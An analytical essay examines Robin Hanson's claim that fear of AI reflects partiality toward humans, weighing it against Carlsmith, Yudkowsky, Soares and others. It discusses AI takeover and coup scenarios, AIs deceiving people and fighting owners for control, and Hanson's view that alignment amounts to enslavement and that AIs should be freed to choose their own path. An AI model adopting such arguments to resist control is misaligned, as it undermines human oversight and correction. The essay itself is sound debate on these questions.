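# Robin Hanson's claim that fear of AI reflects partiality toward humans

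## What Hanson claims about the fear of AI

Robin Hanson is an American economist who argues that much of the fear of advanced artificial intelligence comes from partiality toward humans, and much less of it from good evidence of specific harms. He is an associate professor at George Mason University and, according to his university biography, spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He says he worked as a professional AI researcher from 1984 to 1993. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes what an economy of "ems" would look like. An em is an emulation of a particular human brain running on a computer.

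Hanson most wants to explain the fear that AIs will become far more capable than people, pursue goals that people do not share, and kill or permanently disempower humanity. He calls writers who argue that this could happen "doomers", though "AI-risk writers" is a more neutral name. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prominent of them, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth will most likely die.

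In the usual argument for fearing AI, machines harm people without malice. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two earlier AI-risk writers, described machines that outdo people at manufacturing, science, persuasion and strategy. Such machines would have no reason to bargain with us, because they could make anything we offered better themselves. Unless somebody had programmed them to preserve what humans value, they might destroy it, and us, as a side effect of doing something else. This concern explains the interest in alignment, which means making an AI's goals and conduct match what its makers, or people in general, want. Hanson dislikes the word. He thinks AI-risk writers use "totally aligned" to mean "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled".

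Hanson most often attacks the "foom" scenario, in which one AI improves itself so fast that it overpowers everyone else. In a passage that Arjun Panickssery (2023) excerpted in a linkpost, he listed what this would take. The AI must find a way of improving itself that is far faster than any earlier method and works across a very wide range of tasks and over many orders of magnitude. It must also turn from a tool into an agent with goals of its own, those goals must change radically as it grows, and its owners must fail to notice. He put the probability of the whole sequence at much less than one percent. But Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument about bargaining doesn't depend on such a leap. It would apply to any AI with superior ability and indifference to humans, however slowly it developed them, so refuting foom would address only part of the fear.

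### How the claim developed

Hanson was already disputing AI-risk writers in 2012, when he commented on Muehlhauser and Salamon's "Intelligence Explosion" and recast AI risk as a conflict between generations. He replaced "AI" with "descendants" in one of their passages to show that the worry fits any powerful successors whose values differ from ours. By "descendants" he means all later minds that inherit our traits through genes, culture or design, including AIs. He called the wish to stop progress until someone can guarantee those successors' values "value totalitarianism", though he allowed that it deserved a place among the possible responses. The comment does not offer a theory of why people fear AI.

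In an April 2023 blog post, after ChatGPT had made human-level AI seem much less abstract, Hanson argued that most fear of AI is fear of the future in general. People dislike detailed visions of any distant future, he wrote, and usually protect themselves by dismissing them as science fiction, but chatbots had made that harder. Later that month the online magazine Quillette published his essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, in which he added the charge of othering.

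Othering means treating a group as alien and suspect, and uniting against it, because it differs from one's own. Hanson says it serves a strategic purpose for people who expect a conflict or see a chance to dominate. They unite and refuse to trade, negotiate or exchange ideas with outsiders as they would among themselves. He thinks this is usually a mistake, since over the last few centuries people have mostly done better by drawing enemies into trade than by trying to isolate or destroy them. He attributed the othering of AIs to prejudice against the very idea of "a metal mind" and to a fear of change made worse by ignorance.

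In May 2023 he added the idea of partiality, which means giving more weight to one's own side of an "us and them" divide. After more than a dozen recorded conversations about AI, he proposed in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that differences in partiality toward humans are the best single explanation of why people disagree about the danger. He granted that seeing differences may lead people to other a group, just as othering leads them to see differences.

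Hanson suggested where such partiality might come from in *Fertile Factions*, published the same month. He calls a faction "fertile" if its members carry more of your genes or memes (ideas and habits that pass from mind to mind) than the rest of the population does, as ethnic groups, religions and professions can. Natural selection can directly favour a habit of backing a fertile faction, because the habit spreads the traits of whoever has it. It can't do the same for backing your own sex against the other, or your own generation against all later ones, because your genes and memes are equally present on both sides. People back such factions anyway. Hanson guesses that many separate habits of loyalty, each useful in its own setting, merged into one crude rule of supporting whoever resembles you, and doing so more strongly the stranger the rivals look.

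In *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, his most direct statement of the diagnosis, Hanson described a rule of thumb of being warier of things the more they differ from what is familiar, and argued that it is "misfiring" when people apply it to AIs, which look very strange. Evolution strongly offset this wariness toward our children and grandchildren, whom we love even when they turn out unlike us. But few of our ancestors could help or harm descendants more remote than great-grandchildren, so we didn't evolve a similar affection for distant descendants.

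This is a conjecture about evolution, and Hanson offers no experiment to support it. He also weakens his case by conceding that wariness of unfamiliar things often makes sense because they are harder to predict. That reason applies to a new kind of AI whether or not it counts as a descendant. A commenter on the post pointed out that humans also evolved instincts against predators, parasites and hostile tribes. If AIs end up behaving like any of those, the fear will have been justified.

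Hanson made the family comparison most strongly in his second Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (August 2023), where he called AIs "literally our descendants" and hostility toward them "a huge evolutionary mistake". In September 2025 he raised a new objection in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They hold that a mind's training is a poor guide to what it will want once it is powerful. Hanson replied that the same reasoning would count against any descendants whom training or natural selection had changed.

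### Carlsmith's reconstruction

Hanson spread his case over many short pieces and never laid it out as a formal argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did that for him in January 2024, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*. His version has three steps:

1. People who worry about AI risk fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are likelier to murder everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and likelier to have values whose pursuit would leave the future almost worthless.
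2. In fact, AIs are no likelier than future humans to do such things or to have such values.
3. So the extra fear is best understood as arbitrary partiality toward one's own group, and that is othering.

Carlsmith says the middle step is "where the action is". If AIs really are more likely to kill people, then fearing them more than we fear our grandchildren is ordinary prudence, not arbitrary. He gives the example of Bob, who differs from you in that he likes to murder. Wanting to keep Bob away from power isn't bigotry. Carlsmith accepts that people have a long history of mistaking harmless differences for dangerous ones like Bob's, and thinks we should be very wary of doing it again. That history is a reason to check whether AIs are dangerous, but it can't show that they aren't.

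Hanson defends the middle step by arguing that AIs will resemble us more than AI-risk writers expect and that future humans will resemble us less. Carlsmith thinks Hanson gives too little argument for the claim about AIs, and is more troubled by the claim about future humans.

Hanson also rejects a cruder version of the charge, that people fear AI because they dislike the idea of a mind made of metal. Yudkowsky and others like him are generally happy to care about the welfare of sentient AIs, and it does not bother them that an AI's mind would run on silicon. So this dislike is a poor explanation of what the leading AI-risk writers believe, though it may play some part in the public's fear.

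The three steps leave out Hanson's objection to picturing AIs as a single bloc, which a commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out. The commenter observed that clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else but do not, because they do not see themselves as a side. If AIs are similarly divided, each one that plans a coup risks exposure whenever it tries to recruit another. Hanson's May 2023 synthesis supports this reading, since one of the beliefs he associates with partiality is that AIs vary little and could coordinate a violent revolution. Another commenter replied that this reassurance assumes there are many well-aligned AIs to begin with, and that without them the result might look much the same to us even if the AIs never united.

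### A claim about causes and a claim about warrant

A reader can grant that AIs are no more dangerous than future humans without accepting Carlsmith's third step, because people can be wrong for reasons other than partiality. Hanson makes two claims that need different evidence. The causal claim is that partiality toward humans produces much of the fear. The normative claim is that the fear goes beyond what the evidence supports.

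A fear caused by partiality can still be justified. For example, a villager might bar his door to a foreign pedlar because he dislikes foreigners, when the pedlar happens to have smallpox. A fear can also be mistaken without partiality playing any part. The villager's neighbour, who likes foreigners, might turn away a healthy pedlar because a doctor confused him with another man and wrote to warn her.

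In his 2025 review, Hanson suspected that what he considers Yudkowsky and Soares's mistake came from treating culture as minor relative to DNA, and therefore underrating how much human values will change without AI. That would be a factual error about human history, which a person could make without feeling any special loyalty to humans.

Hanson sometimes separates the two claims himself. In the May 2023 synthesis he wrote that even if he felt much more partial to humans, he would still think it far too early for strong regulation, because an imminent apocalypse requires too many unlikely things to coincide. That is a normative argument, and its soundness does not depend on whether anyone has othered an AI. He also disclosed that he is on the autistic spectrum, which plausibly makes him more tolerant of odd styles of thought than most people, and added that this does not obviously make him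 wrong. That defence is fair, but the people he is diagnosing could equally say that their partiality does not obviously make them wrong.

In *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, Hanson goes straight from diagnosing the fear as a misfiring instinct to condemning it morally. He says that "hate" and "intolerance" are not too strong for the attitude, and that people who have it want to control AIs through "genocide, slavery, lobotomy, or mind-control". Carlsmith, who quotes the passage, calls this language extra charged and says he does not know where Hanson got the genocide. The moral judgment holds only if the AIs have done nothing, and will do nothing, to justify strict control, and a theory about instincts cannot establish that.

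### The fears Hanson accepts

Hanson thinks some fears of AI are reasonable. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he ranks AI fears from most reasonable to most overwrought, and he takes sudden mass unemployment seriously. He divides the world into the AIs, the people who own AIs or the things AIs need (hardware, energy, patents, land), and everyone else. Almost everybody today is in the third group and lives mainly on wages. As AIs become more valuable, wealth shifts toward the AIs and their owners. If this happened quickly, most humans might starve without charity. Hanson does not think a sudden shift is the most likely course, but he thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

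His remedy is "robots-took-most-jobs insurance". Someone defines a trigger, such as a fall in labour force participation from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years, before a set date. A seller then splits a global portfolio of shares, bonds and property into two assets, one that pays only if the trigger occurs and one that pays only if it does not. Workers buy the first, and investors who doubt the trigger will occur buy the second. Since the two always add up to the original portfolio, the seller carries no risk. Hanson estimated that insuring a $30,000 wage would cost about $300 a year if the risk were 1% a year. The scheme assumes that property rights survive the change, so it addresses poverty but not extinction.

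Hanson accepts that a coalition of AIs and their allies might violently seize most property, and that most humans might die as a result. But he argues that any group that believes it has a temporary majority of force could attempt the same, and that working adults could do it to retirees tomorrow. People refrain mainly because they fear being punished or becoming the next target, and he expects AIs to face the same restraints. He also worries about the milder case of AIs rebelling against enslavement, and advises leaving free any AI that might plausibly resent being a slave.

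Hanson proposes a change in the law to deal with foom. *Foom Liability* starts from strict liability, the rule that already covers dynamite and pet tigers, under which the responsible party pays for any damage however careful it was. Courts could hardly collect after a real foom, so he would add punitive damages to lesser accidents that resemble the beginning of one. The formula is D = (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm, M (above zero) and F (above one) are constants chosen by lawmakers, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, intentional deception, greatly changed values and a fight against the owners for control. With F set at 2, an accident involving five of the signs would cost the developer 32 times the base amount, M + H. Developers would also have to carry insurance, since the damage could exceed everything they own.

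He would also require companies to train AI only within secure operating systems. He supports all three measures because they are cheap and would be useful under many assumptions about AI. He opposed the six-month pause in AI research that thousands of people petitioned for in 2023.

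## Are AIs our descendants, and would human descendants differ less?

Hanson argues that we should fear AIs no more than future humans, who he expects will differ greatly from us. In April 2023 he assumed that human culture is very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail; that over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed at rates that roughly tracked technological and economic change; and that this pace will probably rise more than 50-fold in the next century or so. If so, our descendants will soon have values, beliefs and habits far from ours even if nobody builds an AI, and some of us may live long enough to be in conflict with them.

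At 50 times today's rate, 20 years would bring as much change as 1,000 years at today's rate. That is more change than has occurred since the eleventh century, because change was slower than it is now for most of that time.

Speed-ups of this size have happened before, according to Hanson's figures. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased a recorded conversation about AI in which Hanson told the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that 20,000 years ago the economy doubled every 250,000 years, that a few hundred years ago it doubled every 1,000, and that it now doubles about every 15. Growth therefore sped up roughly 250-fold and then 67-fold. Another 50-fold speed-up would have the economy doubling in under four months.

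The step from growth to values is weaker. A thousand years of ordinary history covers about forty generations, each of which could abandon its parents' beliefs. Twenty years is less than one generation, so most of the adults at the end would have been alive at the start. In his 2025 review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson says he doesn't see why he should care about clock time rather than the rate of events that the key creatures experience. That works for ems or AIs, which might think much faster than we do, but not for the biological humans he needs for the comparison.

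How much human descendants would differ from us also depends on what speeds up growth. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Hanson, in Lantz's paraphrase, that he had trouble imagining a civilization whose technology kept advancing but never toward AI. If AI causes the 50-fold rise, a future without AI would change more slowly, and its humans would stay more like us.

Hanson's argument is stronger about the past. He told Mowshowitz that ancient people would dislike that we have abandoned their gods and family lineages, talk back to elders and authorities, are promiscuous and self-indulgent, and put romance above family duty. Mowshowitz thought most of them would come round to our attitudes after the shock wore off. The AI researcher Katja Grace suggested to Hanson that only instrumental values had changed, while core values, including happiness, had stayed the same. Hanson answered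 that the ancients didn't care much about happiness compared with us.

### How this differs from foom

Hanson admits that his default future differs from the foom scenario in three ways. In foom, the descendants come from metal and mathematics instead of bodies, sex and parenting, though he doubts that this can matter so much. Foom also assumes much faster change, which he finds implausible. Finally, in foom a single AI takes off instead of the whole world advancing together, and he thinks this makes the property rights of obsolete humans less likely to be preserved.

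The point about property is a large concession. Older minds that keep their property can retire to the margins of the new economy and live off their investments, but those that lose it may starve or worse. Hanson hopes for peaceful retirement but calls it far from assured in a world where a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would now.

Descendants can also have strange values without killing their elders. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of Hanson's 2012 comment on AI risk observed that generations have disagreed about which god to believe in and which enemies to kill, but that descendants have not typically had both the power and the desire to exterminate their ancestors. Hanson, however, argues that anyone who thinks AIs are far more dangerous than human descendants must believe those descendants will stay relatively safe even when culture changes far faster than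 it does today, and he asks how sure they are of that.

Whether human descendants would differ less from us is a good question, but doubts about them don't give us a reason to fear AIs less. A reader who takes Hanson's forecast seriously could treat the two alike by fearing future humans more.

### More control or less

Carlsmith asks us to suppose that Hanson is right, and that even without AI the values of future humans would drift until the world they made was worthless by our standards. Those humans would be "paperclippers" relative to us, a term from the stock example of an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Carlsmith says that if we care about the future having value, we would then need more control over it.

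Hanson replies that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't manage to fill the future with people more like themselves, so we likewise shouldn't try to make whoever comes after us more like us. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because nearly everybody is glad that the process that created them didn't aim to create somebody else. If we accidentally create a future full of beings who want to maximize suffering, they too will be glad we didn't interfere.

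Carlsmith proposes asking whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they left our values alone. Aristotle defended slavery. If we could explain to him why slavery is wrong and he came to agree, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. In that case, the Greeks were right not to control our values. But Hanson can't argue this way, because he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed. He seems to hold both that the Greeks would be horrified by us even after full reflection and that we should follow their example by not controlling our descendants' values. Carlsmith calls this a recipe for being horrified by the future.

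Hanson also describes control over future values as brainwashing or lobotomy. Carlsmith considers this in a thought experiment. Left alone, a rolling boulder will hit a button and bring a paperclipper called Sally into existence. You push the boulder off course, so that it hits a different button and creates Bill, who believes in moral rules. You haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. A reply under the copy of Hanson's 2012 comment makes a similar argument about choosing between two ways of building an AI, one that produces a friendly AI and one that produces an unfriendly one. It argues that somebody can accuse you of preventing the other AI whichever you choose, and that it makes no moral difference that the unfriendly one is easier to build.

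I expect Hanson's best answer to come from Carlsmith's qualification, in a footnote, that present-day AI training doesn't look like creating a mind from scratch.

Developers alter models that already behave in some way, and Carlsmith agrees that this raises much more serious worries about brainwashing. The example of Sally and Bill settles only the case of minds that don't exist yet, so it leaves open what we may do to existing ones.

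### The descendant argument

Hanson also answers the Greek problem by accepting the horror. In Lantz's paraphrase of the conversation with Mowshowitz, Hanson asked whether you identify with your present features or with a lineage whose later members may be quite unlike you. His intuition was that creatures loyal to their lineage will outcompete creatures loyal to their current form. On this view, if AIs belong to our lineage, we should side with them even when we dislike what they become.

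In his second Quillette essay, Hanson argues that AIs are our descendants, using an unusual definition of "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour. DNA held most of these for billions of years, but he thinks culture has held the larger share in humans for ten thousand years or more. Because we want AIs to share our world, he argues, we are giving them tendencies to express and value things like laughter, love, music, markets, law and democracy. When AIs help to build better AIs, they will tend to pass these tendencies on. He concludes that AIs carry your genes and are your descendants, and that natural selection generally selects for instincts to favour one's descendants, even very different ones.

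Hanson illustrates this with settlers in space. Someone might argue that Earth people now dominate space people, but that space is much bigger, so space people will one day dominate and might even kill everyone on Earth, and therefore nobody should leave. Hanson thinks the mistake is to take sides before the two groups exist. Once they do, it might make sense to promote your own, but until then both are possible descendants of the people alive now, and evolution gives us no general reason to be hostile to one of them. On this view, AIs are also possible descendants, who would have new kinds of minds just as the settlers would live in new places.

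The settlers in this analogy take both their DNA and their culture with them, while AIs take only the culture. AIs also needn't leave, and would compete with us for land and energy here. If rivalry would make sense once both groups exist, people who foresee it have a reason to think about it beforehand. Similarly, a parent can love all her possible children and still avoid an arrangement in which one is likely to kill the others.

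Readers of Hanson's blog disputed the biology. One imagined that some members of a species adopt infants at random from the whole population, and so have more "descendants" without reproducing. The reader asked whether selection would favour this habit. For DNA, it plainly would not. Hanson's definition allows him to reply that culture can spread without birth, since celibate religious orders have lasted for centuries by recruiting. But then selection favours the order's rule, and the monk's own family line still ends with him. Another reader similarly asked in what sense the success of AI heirs, which don't even have a genotype, favours the creature that made them.

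Hanson's earlier post *On Evolved Values* (2021) complicates his argument. He wrote there that when selection acts on physical units together with their cultural features, the whole packages must still tend to favour the reproduction of all their parts. A human being is such a package, and an AI that inherits our jokes and laws while humans die out reproduces only part of it.

Even if the biology were sound, it wouldn't settle what we should do. The reply under Hanson's 2012 comment says that you can call a nuclear weapon design or a computer virus our "child", but that this is no reason to treat it as we treat our children. Someone still has to show that AIs are like descendants in the ways that matter. Hanson tries to do this with his list of inherited traits, and his argument depends mostly on that list. One of his readers asked whether he would support these mind children only if they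 did inherit such things. If his support does depend on that, calling them "descendants" adds little, and the dispute is about what AIs are like.

### Whether the case against AI proves too much

In his 2025 review, Hanson criticized Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that training is a poor guide to what a mind will later want. As he paraphrases it, they argue that someone who knew only how natural selection had shaped humans could not easily have predicted that they would like ice cream or sex with contraception. They conclude that we can't predict what today's AIs will want once they are powerful, and that most of the things they could want will lead them to kill us. They also argue that joy and other valuable states of mind are rare among possible minds, so a future run by AIs will contain little of value.

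Hanson objects that this would "prove way too much". Divide all future creatures who change through training or selection into a small "us" and a big "them". We can't predict what they will want, and they will be stronger, so they will kill us, and we must prevent them from existing. The division could be between any two groups of humans. He adds three doubts about the premises:

- Joy and happiness may be common among minds.
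- Past training or selection may tell us something about what a mind will want, even if it doesn't tell us everything.
- Influence may not all have to come early. There could be a long period in which people respond to what AIs do and reward the behaviour they like.

A commenter on the review replied with an analogy to car engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't make an engine, but it doesn't follow that every change to an engine's design will wreck it. Random changes to the blueprint will ruin it, but changes by someone competent may be fine. In the same way, the commenter argued, good futures come from fun-loving beings who deliberately make other fun-loving beings. This addresses the word "any" in Hanson's objection, but it doesn't explain why Mowshowitz, who is very worried about AI, told Hanson he would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC. Nobody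 engineered the four thousand years of cultural change since then, so something other than careful design kept those values tolerable to him.

Yudkowsky and Soares would probably say that children grow up to share human values because they have human brains. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that neither infants nor AIs start as blank slates. Parents can't program a baby to behave however they like, and the lessons that work on children depend on what is already in their brains. People take love, humour and anger at being shoved for granted because other humans share them. A little kindness and a few lectures about the golden rule won't give an AI human morality.

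This is a good answer to the charge of proving too much. We know that our great-grandchildren will have brains much like ours unless somebody re-engineers them, not only that some process will have shaped them. Hanson replies that culture makes humans quite pliable too, and he sees much less difference in pliability between humans and AIs than his opponents do. Culture has changed many things, from gods to sexual manners, but it could still have left a good deal unchanged. The appeal to similar brains is weaker for ems that have evolved for a long time and for humans with heavily edited genes, so AI-risk writers who rely on it ought to worry more about those.

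Hanson's objection is stronger against another of Yudkowsky's ideas, the fragility of value. In the essay that followed his piece on othering, Carlsmith explains the reasoning behind this idea roughly as follows. Two goals can agree across all the ordinary cases in which people compare them, but a very powerful optimizer searches far beyond those cases, where the goals no longer agree. The best possible world by one goal may therefore be no better than a random one by the other. This reasoning doesn't require the goals to differ by any particular amount, or their owners to be machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of one perfect experience, which Yudkowsky regards as the loss of nearly everything. If they still felt that way on reflection, they would be paperclippers relative to Yudkowsky.

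Yudkowsky doesn't draw that conclusion, and Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. But the reason they would do better might apply to some AIs too. If small differences between people don't lead to disaster, that is some evidence about how much an AI could differ from us without disaster.

Hanson's doubt about prediction got some support in January 2026, in comments under a repost of *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* Falk Lieder argued that the taste for ice cream was predictable after all. In his account, a limited mind needs detectors for useful things such as sugar, and because these detectors check only a few features, something new that resembles those things will set them off. Erich Grunewald replied that this explanation works for ice cream but not for peacocks' tails, poetry, chess or monasticism. He allowed that Lieder's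 account might let us predict that such failures are likely, but not which ones will occur.

In the same discussion, Vasco Grilo quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry's comparison of AIs to dogs. Breeders made dogs friendly by controlling which ones reproduced, and people now have the same control over AIs. This supports Hanson's hope for a long period of rewarding good behaviour, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his view. The subtitle of the Quillette essay calls for freeing our artificial descendants to choose what they will become, and by Boudry's criterion an animal that escapes human control over its breeding has gone feral.

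### What would make a successor welcome

Several of Hanson's opponents say they would be happy with strange successors. Nate Soares (2023), in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, says he would count it as a win if the future were full of weird artificial minds having fun in ways he could barely understand, but he expects a future with no fun or wonder in it. He separates narrow desires, such as his liking for vanilla ice cream, from broad ones, such as wanting alien minds to get whatever satisfies them. He says the broad ones are still human values, and our wishing an ant queen well doesn't make her wish us well. On the book's website, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, he and Yudkowsky say they would feel betrayed if humanity created thinking, feeling machines and then enslaved them.

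Simple partiality is therefore a poor explanation of Soares's fear, since he and Hanson want something similar from the future and disagree about whether it will arrive unaided. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, still commented that Soares hadn't engaged with Hanson's position. As Christiano understands that position, humans have already benefited from earlier changes of values, and shouldn't make huge sacrifices or build a permanent slave society to stop the next one. He also takes Hanson to believe that the sterile paperclip future persuades people only because it is so unrealistic. Hanson did tell Grace, in Lantz's paraphrase, that the paperclipper is a cartoonish extreme that no plausible evolutionary setting would produce. He also told Mowshowitz that uniformity on a vast scale would disappoint him.

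In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander says he wants our successors to be conscious, to exist as distinct individuals, and to care about things like art and philosophy. A paperclip maximizer would study physics because physics is useful, but it might have no use for music, which in humans may be an accident of how our brains work. The essay is about Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had accused Elon Musk of being a "specieist", and about enthusiasts for accelerating technology, but its criteria also apply to Hanson's mind children.

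Even successors who passed every test would not be entitled to take over by force. Alexander imagines an advanced alien fleet coming to kill us for Earth's resources. We would be right to stop it, and he thinks calling that prejudice would be very odd, like calling a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. Hanson defends property rights and mostly expects AIs to respect them, so he and Alexander largely agree on the principle. But Alexander, unlike Hanson, doubts that AIs he could accept will appear unless people work to make them that way.

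### Cultural drift

Since 2023 Hanson has become much less relaxed about changing values. He now worries about cultural drift, his term for cultures changing in ways that selection no longer corrects, so that they become less able to survive. At the Manifest conference in 2024 he said the problem scared him. According to a listener's outline, *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he thinks selection between whole cultures matters more than selection within them, and that the same is true of species. In the last couple of hundred years the number of separate cultures has fallen sharply, and there is less famine and war to weed out cultures that work badly. Change now happens mostly inside the few cultures that remain.

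According to Lantz, Hanson's most confident prediction in 2023 was that our descendants would be adaptive to their circumstances, and he offered the long record of value change as a reason to let it continue. If selection no longer corrects those changes, part of his case is weaker, because that record is a poor guide to the next few centuries, with or without AI.

In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson considers AI as a possible cure for cultural drift. He observes that people who don't want capitalism to control more of human life seem readier to let it control the world of AIs. Competition there might be strong enough to end the drift, provided human-level AI or ems arrive before our civilization falls. He sees two obstacles: people might love AIs too much and protect them from capitalism, or hate them too much and legally bind them to human culture. He suggests it would be best to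 treat AIs as neither sacred nor satanic.

A reader asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. The same reader complained that Hanson conflates several meanings of "adaptive": a culture's ability to spread, its members' ability to have children, and an AI's ability to make money for its owner. An AI could make its owner a lot of money without helping humans spread their culture or have children.

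The proposed cure is also in tension with the descendant argument, in which AIs are our heirs because they carry our culture. The cure works only if competition gives AIs a different culture, and they may keep less of ours the better it works.

Hanson returned to the theme in 2025 in "A Successor Must be Adaptive", an interview with Daniel Faggella for the podcast The Trajectory. Faggella's series is about which posthuman minds deserve to steer the future, but in his summary of the episode, the successor is whatever more adaptive order replaces ours after it collapses. Adaptiveness is a test of whether something will last. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree that a ruthless AI would pass that test, which is much of why they fear it.

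In *The End Of Culture*, Hanson says that, apart from terrible or infeasible options, the most promising fixes for cultural drift all replace accidental variation and selection of culture with "deliberate steering". This is in tension with his 2012 criticism of "value totalitarianism". Steering a culture so that it survives is less restrictive than fixing its values permanently, but someone still has to choose the direction. A reader of the post commented that a company can define its members, leaders and goals, while a modern society can't easily decide who is steering or which values count as adaptation.

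## What polls, conversations and surveys show about partiality

Hanson's claim that partiality causes much of the fear of AI is about people's minds, so an obvious way to test it is to ask them. He did some of this in spring 2023, with polls on Twitter (now X) and a series of recorded conversations.

### Hanson's polls

Hanson reported in Quillette that he had asked his 77,000 followers which AI fear worried them most. Most respondents chose an AI takeover that ends with everybody dead, rather than one of the milder fears in his essay, such as unemployment or persuasive propaganda. Hanson called this the fear of foom, but a reader of the essay thought this answer also covered scenarios in which AI improves slowly. Somebody who expects AIs to become deadly over twenty years might well have chosen it.

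Polls on X reach only the followers who see them and choose to vote. *Likelihood of an anti-AI backlash* reports a poll by another user, who got 1,203 votes from 124,000 followers, or about 1%, and described them as mostly male, college-educated and "somewhat ornery". At that rate Hanson would have received about 770 votes. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, but that margin doesn't apply when people choose whether to take part. Many of Hanson's followers had also seen him argue about foom, so they were more likely than most people to have it in mind. His poll is therefore reasonable evidence about people who follow the AI debate, but poor evidence about the public.

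Asking people for their greatest worry also doesn't show how likely they think it is. Someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone and a 60% chance of taking her job may still name extinction.

Hanson also reported that most respondents worried far more about unaligned AIs than about unaligned humans. They presumed that unaligned humans would still share far more of our values, but in his words they "really can't explain much about why". That doesn't make them prejudiced, since most people who believe that smoking causes cancer couldn't say much about how. The respondents did give a reason for worrying more about AIs, and Yudkowsky and Soares have defended something close to it by pointing out that humans have similar brains.

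### The conversations and the one-factor model

Hanson invited people to these conversations partly because of a rumour about a forecasting tournament. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania had compared experts' estimates of AI risk with those of "superforecasters", people with strong records in prediction. Hanson heard that they had done the same for nuclear weapons, bioterrorism and carbon dioxide, and that AI was the only topic on which long discussion failed to close the gap between the two groups. This matched his own experience that the two sides talk past each other.

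*AI Risk Convo Synthesis* lists 14 conversations with 16 people, including Aaronson, Grace, Mowshowitz, the economist James Miller, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the philosopher Agnes Callard. Hanson seems to have kept adding conversations to the synthesis after drawing his conclusion, because it came out in May 2023, and *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, a list on his university's website, dates the item by one of the 16, Tom Edwards, to that August.

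His one-factor model, in which partiality toward humans best explains the disagreement, draws on a comparison with race, gender and nationality. People who favour their own side of such a divide tend to think worse of the other side's abilities and motives, and to believe that the members of each side share some essence. Hanson saw the same pattern in views about AI. In his account, people who are more partial to humans tend to:

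- expect human values to change slowly and to stay within limits set by some human core;
- credit past changes in values to reason and evidence more than to random social forces;
- believe that goodwill keeps the peace among humans, where Hanson credits law and competition;
- expect AIs to start out less like us, to change further and faster, and to be more selfish and deceptive;
- put a lower moral value on AIs' experiences, or doubt that AIs will have any.

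Hanson disagrees with nearly all of this. He expects early AIs to share many of our habits and values because companies will build them to fill human jobs. He expects their values to drift along with ours while AIs are a minority of the economy, and to keep drifting with less human influence once AIs dominate it.

In a note added to the post, Hanson said the correlations among these views are the evidence that partiality is an important force, because without partiality they would be "puzzling and hard to explain".

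The conversations are weak support for this, because Hanson judged both how partial his guests were and what they believed. He also already had the theory in mind. According to the front page of his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, he posted *Fertile Factions*, his account of where partiality comes from, on 3 May and the synthesis on 11 May. A better study would have measured partiality separately, perhaps by asking guests how they felt about AIs before anyone mentioned danger.

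The guests were not a neutral sample either. The hosts of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless invited Hanson on after an episode with Yudkowsky had left them with "existential dread". A listener could still fear AI after accepting their summary of Hanson's view, which was that AI won't kill us all but we might become its pets, and that a civil war with AIs is more likely than one AI consuming everybody.

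Aaronson's reasons for worrying about AI had little to do with loyalty to humans. In the comments under his *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*, he pointed out that humans have displaced less intelligent species and that technologically advanced civilizations have wiped out less advanced ones. He added that AIs could already write code, make multi-step plans and deceive people on purpose. He took this as grounds for "radical uncertainty" and for urgent research. The conquerors in his second example were human, so his argument is about differences in power and would apply equally to powerful human descendants.

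### Where the partiality might come from

In *Fertile Factions*, Hanson compares the spread of loyalty beyond the groups where it is useful to the broadening of sexual desire. Evolution selected for the kinds of sex that produce children, but people came to want many kinds that don't.

Hanson's closest parallel to AI is "mirror life", organisms made of mirror-image versions of the usual biochemicals. Ordinary germs couldn't infect a mirror child, so some parents might want one, and other people might unite to stop them. Hanson thinks opposing mirror children would make evolutionary sense only for people who expect to be less able than average to take advantage of the change. He says the same about opposing the creation of AIs that aren't permanently enslaved.

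This exception could cover almost everyone. If a few thousand developers decide most of what AIs inherit from us, they raise the average, and nearly everyone else falls below it. Hanson's best answer is that AIs would enlarge civilization so much that even a smaller share of it might contain more of your ideas than you could otherwise pass on. That works only if AIs carry your ideas, and one reader of the post objected that AIs might be completely alien to all of us. Another reader suggested that partiality arose for a different reason, because backing your own group shows others that you are a good ally. Loyalty to humans might then benefit you even if it did nothing for your genes.

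The theory also has trouble explaining why people disagree. If everyone inherited the same crude rule, it might make people wary of AI on average, but it wouldn't make Yampolskiy more worried than Hanson. Hanson's remark that autism may make him more tolerant of odd styles of thought comes closest to explaining such differences. If he is right, autistic people should fear AI less than others with similar knowledge of it. A survey could check this, but Hanson offers no such data.

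### Do correlated views reveal partiality?

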